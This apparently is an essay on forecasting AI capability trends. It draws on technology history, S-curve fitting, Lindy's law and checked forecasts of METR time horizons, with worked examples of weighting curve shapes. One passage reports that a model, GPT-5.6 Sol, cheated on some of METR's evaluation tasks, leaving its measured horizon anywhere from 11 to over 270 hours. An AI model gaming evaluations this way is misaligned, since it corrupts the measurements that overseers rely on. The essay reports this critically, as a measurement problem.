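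Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond's parameters give a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95 percent range from 2 cents to about $1.13 and about a 5 percent chance that the price doesn't fall at all. They had 33 years of data for this forecast.

Their results may be somewhat too favourable to trend extrapolation. They began with 66 technologies and left out 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was also some evidence that progress was slightly slower than predicted.

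### A century of shrinking doubling times

Over longer periods, information technology has improved faster than exponentially. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied storage, bandwidth and computing speed, measuring each in absolute terms and per dollar. Five of the six resulting series went back to the nineteenth century. Doubling times had shrunk in all six, and the data were inconsistent with a constant rate of exponential growth.

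The data could not show which faster curve was right. A hyperbola and an exponential with a single break both fitted significantly better than a plain exponential, and a double exponential fitted nearly as well as those two. The faster curves were nearly indistinguishable over the period the data covered, but their extrapolations diverged widely, so even a hundred years of data may not be enough to identify a curve. Moss had the same difficulty with METR's time horizons.

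The 2011 and 2013 results are compatible, because a slowly bending curve looks exponential over a few decades. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less. The 2011 study also warns against relying on a fitted break. If a trend has changed once, the fit doesn't rule out another change.

### Trends that stopped and trends that kept going

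From 1986 to 2003, the clock frequency of Intel's processors (the number of cycles they run per second) rose about 200-fold, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). The number of transistors on them also rose about 200-fold. Both doubled roughly every 2.2 years, and there was no reason in the curves themselves to expect that only one would continue.

At that rate, clock speeds would have risen from 3 gigahertz in 2003 to about 27 in 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* cites predictions of about 30 gigahertz. But *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) describes how Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. A 2014 desktop processor ran at up to 4.4 gigahertz, only slightly faster than one from 2004, but it had about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million.

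People who studied heat could see the problem coming about five years ahead because they knew the mechanism, whereas extrapolation alone could not have warned them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* describes a 1999 talk by Fred Pollack, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, with a chart comparing the heat given off by each square centimetre of a chip with that of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

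The effect went well beyond clock speed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that the speed of ordinary single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, improved by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and much more slowly after that. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, but the added cores helped only with work that programmers could divide among them.

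*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially, partly because some chips were getting larger, although researchers had long predicted that this would end. Growth in transistor density has gradually slowed. Moore predicted in 1965 that density would double every year and in 1975 that it would double every two years. By 2022, doubling took more than three years, according to *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022). Growth in memory chip capacity slowed similarly. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote a textbook account in which capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

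Aircraft speed records show that an accelerating trend may not last. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, then by 129 a year until 1965. The last record in the data is from 1976. Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, puts that record at about 3,500 kilometres per hour and attributes the plateau to engine limits and a lack of economic or political interest in flying faster.

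Alexander gives solar power as an example of the opposite mistake. Year after year, the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that new solar capacity would level off, but it kept growing at about the same rate. United Nations demographers likewise kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon level off. They were right that the fall must end eventually, but they had no reliable way to tell when.

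### Jumps worth a century of progress

A few technologies have advanced in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been gaining 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800, which is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years.

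They counted 88 jumps of at least 10 years, of which 39 were at least 100 years. Many of these came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Only 14 of the large jumps were clear departures from a well-defined trend. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

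Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT per unit of weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, an advance equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Gradual progress can cause a jump when a technology has to pass some threshold before it can be used for a task. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic as an example. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not compete with ships on that route until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did in 1919, the record speed for the crossing roughly quadrupled at once. An AI agent that gradually becomes more reliable could cause a similar jump in some kinds of work once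 it is reliable enough to use unsupervised.

Some jumps also begin a period of faster progress. After researchers discovered a new family of superconductors in 1986, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Reasoning models may similarly have caused a jump in the ECI followed by a steeper slope.

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fitted the Royal Navy's largest ships better. The hyperbolic trend would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Grace's impression is that ship sizes then changed little for a while, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

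Two of the 38 trends were about AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped by as much as 10 years' worth of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image recognition competition in 2012, didn't reduce the error rate by that much either, but the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with.

### Estimating an S-curve's ceiling too early

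Every exponential trend has to end, but it is hard to estimate the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to early data. The estimate depends entirely on how much growth has already slowed. At 5 percent of the ceiling, a logistic curve's proportional growth rate has fallen by only 5 percent from its initial value, and a forecaster has to estimate that initial value from the same noisy data.

With perfect measurements there would be no difficulty. Three evenly spaced values y₀, y₁ and y₂ determine the ceiling, K, exactly. If u stands for 1/y,

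1/K = (u₀·u₂ − u₁²) / (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

The table uses a curve with a true ceiling of 100 that passes through 1, 3.9, 13.9, 39.3 and 72.1 at equal intervals. It shows the ceiling this formula gives from the three latest values when the last one is slightly wrong.

| Last true value | Reads 10% too low | 5% too low | Exact | 5% too high | 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9 | 42 | 60 | 100 | 258 | No ceiling |
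| 39.3 | 67 | 81 | 100 | 128 | 172 |
| 72.1 | 79 | 89 | 100 | 114 | 130 |

If progress follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and has reached 14, a 5 percent error in one measurement can put the estimated ceiling as low as 60 or as high as 258. If the measurement is 10 percent too high, growth looks faster than exponential and the fit gives no ceiling. Once progress passes the inflection point at 50, the same errors change the estimate much less. More data points help, but METR's time-horizon estimates can be off by a factor of two, which is why the logistic curve fitted to them in early 2026 failed so soon.

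Even a visible slowdown may be misleading. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves that disappear over longer periods. Progress in lithography, the optical process that prints circuits on chips, once seemed to be flattening, but the slowdown did not last.

### The Lindy argument

Without a reliable ceiling, Alexander proposes a rule of thumb for trends that nobody understands, known as Lindy's law: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we probably aren't seeing it at a special moment. If we come across a trend at a random point in its life, there is an even chance that we are in the first half, in which case it has at least as long left as it has already lasted. In general, for a trend that is a years old,

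chance that it ends within y more years = y / (a + y)

Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The median forecast is then that the era will last another seven years, and the chance that it will end within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

This forecast is very loose. By the same formula, the 90 percent range for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years. The forecast also depends on when the trend began. The chance of a change within two years falls to about 13 percent if the trend started with AlexNet in 2012, and is about 50 percent if it started with the first reasoning models in late 2024. The rule estimates only when the trend will change, so the change could be an acceleration as well as a slowdown.

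Critics object that the rule suits only some kinds of lifetime. A person who has lived for 100 years won't live for another 100. Growth trends can be like this too, because rapid growth uses up whatever allows it, such as investors' money or factory capacity. People are also more likely to notice a trend late in its life, when it has become famous, so they don't ask about it at a random moment. By 2003, processor clocks had been getting faster for about 32 years. The rule would have given a 3 percent chance that the trend would end within a year, while an engineer who had seen Pollack's chart would have put the chance much higher.

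Alexander replies that the rule is a default for people with no other information, and that anyone who forecasts an earlier end should explain what they know. I think this is fair, but it limits how much we can learn about AI from the rule. Forecasters have information about spending, chips and energy. Most of it points to slower growth in computing power from about 2029, and it is better evidence than the age of the trend.

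### How far AI resembles these cases

Most of the hindcasting studies measure the cost of a product that stays roughly the same, such as a watt of solar capacity. The closest equivalent in AI is the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Time horizons and ECI scores measure how good the best product is, so they are more like aircraft speeds or processor clock frequencies. Progress on measures of that kind can stop abruptly while other measures of the same technology keep improving.

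AI has also moved much faster than the technologies in these studies. The fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 53 was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every 10 months, while the time horizons METR measures have doubled every four to seven months. The clock speeds of Intel's chips took 17 years to rise 200-fold, and time horizons rose by about as much in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Clock speeds and time horizons are very different quantities, but if a trend ends because it has used up some resource, a faster trend should end after fewer years. Experience with slower technologies might then lead people to expect AI's current pace to last longer than it will.

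However, developers can change what they scale up, as AI companies did when they turned to reasoning training and chipmakers did when they turned from faster clocks to more cores. Adding cores sustained only part of the earlier progress, because many programs could not use them. Similarly, reasoning training may help mainly with tasks whose results a program can check.

Unlike earlier technologies, AI may come to do most of the research that improves it. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, which may be one reason information technology improved superexponentially over the past century. But people still did most of the research, so none of these histories shows how fast a technology improves once it can take over that work.

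## Forecasting when the shape of the curve is uncertain

The history of other technologies does not show which curve AI will follow, so a forecaster has to give some weight to several. Since early 2025 people have published forecasts that assume steady exponential growth, acceleration or slowdown, and some are now old enough to check.

### Forecasts that have met their test

Most of these forecasts are about METR's time horizons, which METR last updated on 20 November 2026. METR used new tasks for that update, so comparisons with its older figures are rough. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table treats a working week as a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours.

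| Forecast | Assumed shape | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, March 2025 | Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 7.5 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Chart published with *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superexponential | 4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025 | Reached in early 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Exponential, slightly faster than the long-run trend | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
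| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | S-curve | A ceiling of roughly 3.5 hours | Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours that month |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Fast exponential, then a slower one | A slowdown in 2026 or 2027 | None by November 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Exponential at the recent fast pace | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

Time horizons kept growing exponentially, but faster than METR's trend of doubling every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025, and three doublings over the next 21 months would have given 7.5 hours, less than a fifth of the actual horizon. METR's original paper noted that horizons might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, though it had data on only six models for that period. Doubling every four months would have given about 36 hours. In early 2026, Fox extended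 the slower trend in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* and expected AI to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's work a year later and a year's work in 2031. AI managed week-long tasks more than a year earlier than Fox expected. If horizons double every 3.6 months, month-long tasks would follow in mid-2027.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent pace was faster. Seven weeks later, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Besides that estimate, Cotra cited Opus 4.6 solving 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents building a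 web browser and a C compiler.

So far, Cotra's January forecast has been more accurate than the revision. If the horizon was 40 hours in late November and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 50 hours at the end of the year. That would be a little above the January forecast's 80th percentile and half the revised guess. The newest models may be ahead of that trend, so the comparison isn't final. Cotra's January forecast of 169 for the ECI was also too low, since Fable 5.2 reached 174.

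The accelerating path in *AI 2027* has looked too fast at some points and on schedule at others. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, and horizons had to grow nearly tenfold by the end of the year to match the published chart. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the chart was off by only a few months. The chart also contained an error. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that 80 percent horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the underlying model.

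That central path reaches a horizon of three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The horizon would have to double about every eight weeks to get there from Mythos Preview's four hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 22 hours by then. The path matched the data for 2025, but most of its acceleration comes after that year.

None of the predicted slowdowns has arrived yet, although the period covered by the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* runs through 2027. Some forecasters now estimate faster progress than before. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

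Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has sped up progress there to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. By this estimate, Anthropic's speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although time horizons are behind it.

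Errors in other forecasts also depended on the measure. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse, forecasters expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 81 percent. But they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual combined revenue.

These outcomes are too closely related to count as separate tests of the curve's shape. METR's slow trend, the S-curve and the early slowdown predictions all failed because horizons grew quickly after 2024. Suppose a forecaster gives an accelerating curve a 20 percent chance, and each of six results is three times as likely under acceleration as under the alternatives. If the results were independent, together they would raise that chance above 99 percent. If all six have the same cause and count as one result, they raise it only to 43 percent.

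The record is strong evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, and against relying on one doubling time estimated from all the data since 2019. It is much weaker evidence on whether growth is exponential or mildly superexponential, because the two curves had barely diverged by the time anyone checked.

### How to combine several shapes

A forecaster should start with the quantity that matters to the decision. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how long a task the agent can reliably complete in the company's own code. That length may be far shorter than the agent's 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks. A government preparing for automated AI research needs to know how much AI speeds up that research.

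Forecasting the same event from more than one quantity helps. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been using time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, and disagreement about superexponential growth leads to vastly different dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers.

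The next step is to choose a scale. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate uplift minus 1, so that zero means AI gives no help. An increase in uplift from 1.5 to 2 is then a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. For time horizons, the natural scale is the logarithm of hours, because errors are roughly proportional to the length of the horizon.

The forecaster then lists several shapes and gives each a weight before checking how well they fit the data. These weights should be based on knowledge of mechanisms and other technologies. Limits on spending and chips make a slowdown more likely, while research feedback makes acceleration more likely. Trends in other technologies often lasted for decades, which is evidence for continued exponential growth. An abrupt break also deserves some weight, since reasoning models caused one so recently.

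After fitting each shape to the same data, the forecaster tests it on results left out of the fit, as Epoch AI did with its eight curves. To update, the forecaster multiplies each shape's weight by the probability of the new result under that shape, then rescales the weights to add up to 100 percent.

The final forecast is the weighted average of the probabilities from all the shapes. Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, describes a forecaster who gives equal weight to a quadratic and a power-law trend and wants to know when horizons will reach 125 years. With Moss's stricter version of the 80 percent horizon, the mean dates are December 2030 and September 2031, which average to spring 2031. Including the linear trend, with a mean date of August 2034, and weighting all three equally moves the average to mid-2032. Adding the saturating curve, which almost never reaches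 125 years, would leave no meaningful average date. A forecast that gives the probability of reaching that level by each year avoids this problem.

A result that was unlikely under every candidate curve needs separate treatment. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In the median remaining simulation, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

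When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations. Even in the most aggressive forecast, fewer than one simulation in 25 had matched the November figure, so the result depends heavily on the unusual parameter values in those runs. A model that gave a low probability to what happened may also have the wrong structure. They looked for faults in their model but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

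### A worked example with two doubling times

Suppose the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours today and is doubling every four months. On the constant curve, every doubling takes four months. On the shortening curve, the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On the slowing curve, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. The number of doublings after t months is

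constant: t/4

shortening: ln(1 − t/40) / ln(0.9)

slowing: ln(1 + t/20) / ln(1.2)

The shortening curve reaches infinity after 40 months. The slowing curve has no ceiling, but after 15 months its next doubling takes seven months, the same as in METR's original trend.

| Months from now | Slowing | Constant | Shortening | Shortening divided by constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 108 hours | 113 hours | 117 hours | 1.03 |
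| 12 | 239 | 320 | 418 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 459 | 905 | 2,040 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 801 | 2,560 | 16,600 | 6.5 |

At about 2,000 working hours a year, the two-year forecasts are roughly five months, 15 months and eight years of work. But after one year, the forecast with a shortening doubling time is only 1.3 times the one with a constant doubling time, a lead of about six weeks of progress.

Measurement errors are larger than that. The choice of tasks alone can often change a recent horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and the gap between the curves doesn't reach a factor of two until month 17. The upper limit of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the central estimate, and the gap doesn't get that wide until month 23. Counting from November 2026, data of today's quality could therefore distinguish the curves sometime between April and October 2028. Measuring more models would reduce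 random errors, but not errors from the task suite they all share.

Uncertainty about the current rate makes the shapes harder to tell apart. A constant doubling time of 3.5 months gives the same horizon after one year as the curve with the shortening doubling time, and the two differ by at most 11 percent during that year. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, so a forecaster could easily mistake one curve for the other.

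### How the weights change the forecast

The next table combines the three curves under different weights. It assumes that if a curve is right, the measured horizon has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of that curve's central forecast (a normal error on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling). Real errors would probably grow with time, so the two-year figures somewhat understate the uncertainty.

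| Weights: slowing / constant / shortening | Median after 1 year | Median after 2 years | Chance of under 500 hours after 2 years | Chance of over 10,000 hours after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 45 / 5 | 280 hours | 1,470 hours | 13% | 5% |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 310 | 2,300 | 8% | 17% |
| 10 / 40 / 50 | 360 | 6,250 | 3% | 39% |

The weights have little effect on the one-year forecast. The medians range only from 280 to 360 hours, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown and one who expects an explosion can make nearly the same plans. The weights matter more over two years, when the highest median is about four times the lowest and the chance of passing 10,000 hours (five working years) varies eightfold.

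Almost all of the probability of each extreme outcome comes from one curve. With weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent, the shortening curve has a fifth of the weight but accounts for 93 percent of the chance of passing 10,000 hours. The slowing curve accounts for 94 percent of the chance of staying under 500 hours. Anyone preparing for an extreme outcome therefore learns more by examining the weight on the curve that produces it than by improving the fit of all three.

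Averaging the hours directly would hide this. With the same weights, the average of the three central forecasts is about 4,800 hours, more than twice the median, and over two thirds of it comes from the shortening curve. Reporting only that average would suggest that a horizon around that length is likely, though none of the three central forecasts is close to it.

New measurements change the weights slowly at first. Suppose the measured horizon after one year is 418 hours, exactly as the shortening curve predicts. With the errors assumed above, this result is only slightly less likely under the constant curve, so the shortening curve's weight rises from 20 to 23 percent. If the horizon instead matches the shortening curve's two-year forecast of 16,600 hours, that curve's weight rises from 20 to 94 percent. A forecaster who switches to the shortening curve after one matching year is overreacting,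 unless other evidence supports the change.

### Common mistakes

A forecaster who chooses the period after seeing the data can get very different doubling times. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the time horizon grew from 94 minutes to 173, or one doubling every eight months, which looked like a return to the old slow trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same month with a horizon of 289 minutes, and ending the period with that model instead gives one doubling every four and a half months. To avoid this problem, a forecaster can fix the start date and the rule for including models before seeing the data, then report results for several start dates.

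One impressive model is also weak evidence of a new trend. On 20 February 2026, METR added two models to its chart. Opus 4.6 had nearly three times the horizon of Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.3-Codex had a shorter horizon than its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," and concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

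A forecast should start from the trend fitted to all the data, not from the latest record, as Opus 4.6 shows. Three doublings from its 12-hour time horizon give 96 hours by the end of the year, close to Cotra's revised guess. But going from 12 hours in February to 40 in November takes only 1.7 doublings, or one every five and a half months. That looks like a slowdown if Opus 4.6 is the starting point, even though the trend METR fitted to all its data has a shorter doubling time.

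Extrapolating beyond the range of a test adds a different kind of error. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite take people 16 hours or longer. Metavert also describes METR's attempt in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

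Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. In the Planned Obsolescence essay that revised the January forecast, Cotra argues that people can usually divide a month-long software project into parts, and that most year-long projects may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, an AI that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing it.

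Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But the possibility makes it unclear what 16,600 hours means in the worked example. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring how many calendar days a large human team would need instead. The hours one person would need could soon grow superexponentially even if the underlying difficulty, measured in team days, grows steadily.

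People also mistake a straight line on a logarithmic chart for a law. The line summarises past growth in computing power, data, staff and methods, and its slope changes when that growth speeds up or slows down. Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the latest point, which protects well against a noisy measurement, but even a well-measured slope can change. The seven-month line was straight for five years, yet extending it gave a date for week-long tasks that was more than a year too late.

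Forecasters make a related mistake when they keep a scenario's shape and adjust only its speed, because progress can be ahead of the scenario on one measure and behind on another. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By November the group thought AI-driven acceleration was ahead of the scenario.

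### Observations that should change the weights

The next few years of data will be more useful if forecasters decide now how they would respond to it. The table shows which way each observation should move the weights in the worked example.

| Observation | Curve that should gain weight |
|---|---|
| Several companies' models stay above the constant curve on tasks much longer than a working week | Shortening |
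| Research speed-up keeps rising at more than one company, measured the same way each time | Shortening |
| Each doubling of the horizon takes fewer than 5 ECI points | Shortening |
| New models fall back to Epoch AI's straight line and keep to it | Constant |
| Growth in computing power slows, but software improves fast enough to make up for it | Constant |
| Growth in computing power slows, and capability gains shrink soon afterwards | Slowing |
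| Companies spend much more on agents, but success on hard research tasks stops rising | Slowing |

Data on agent spending helps forecasters only when they compare it with results. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, more than twice as much as in September. Greater use may speed up research further if success rates keep rising as quickly as spending, but returns are diminishing if spending keeps doubling while success rates level off.

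A growing gap between test results and everyday work would be a reason to forecast real work separately, though it wouldn't show which curve METR's horizons follow.

Some observations should barely change the weights. One is a single record with a wide error range, even if it is far above the trend. Another is a benchmark score that levels off near 100 percent, which would happen on any of the three curves.

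Forecasters should also treat a deliberate slowdown separately. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump oppose. If companies did slow down, the forecast for the next few years should move towards the slowing curve. But the slowdown wouldn't be evidence that AI was getting harder to improve, and progress could speed up again once companies stopped holding back.
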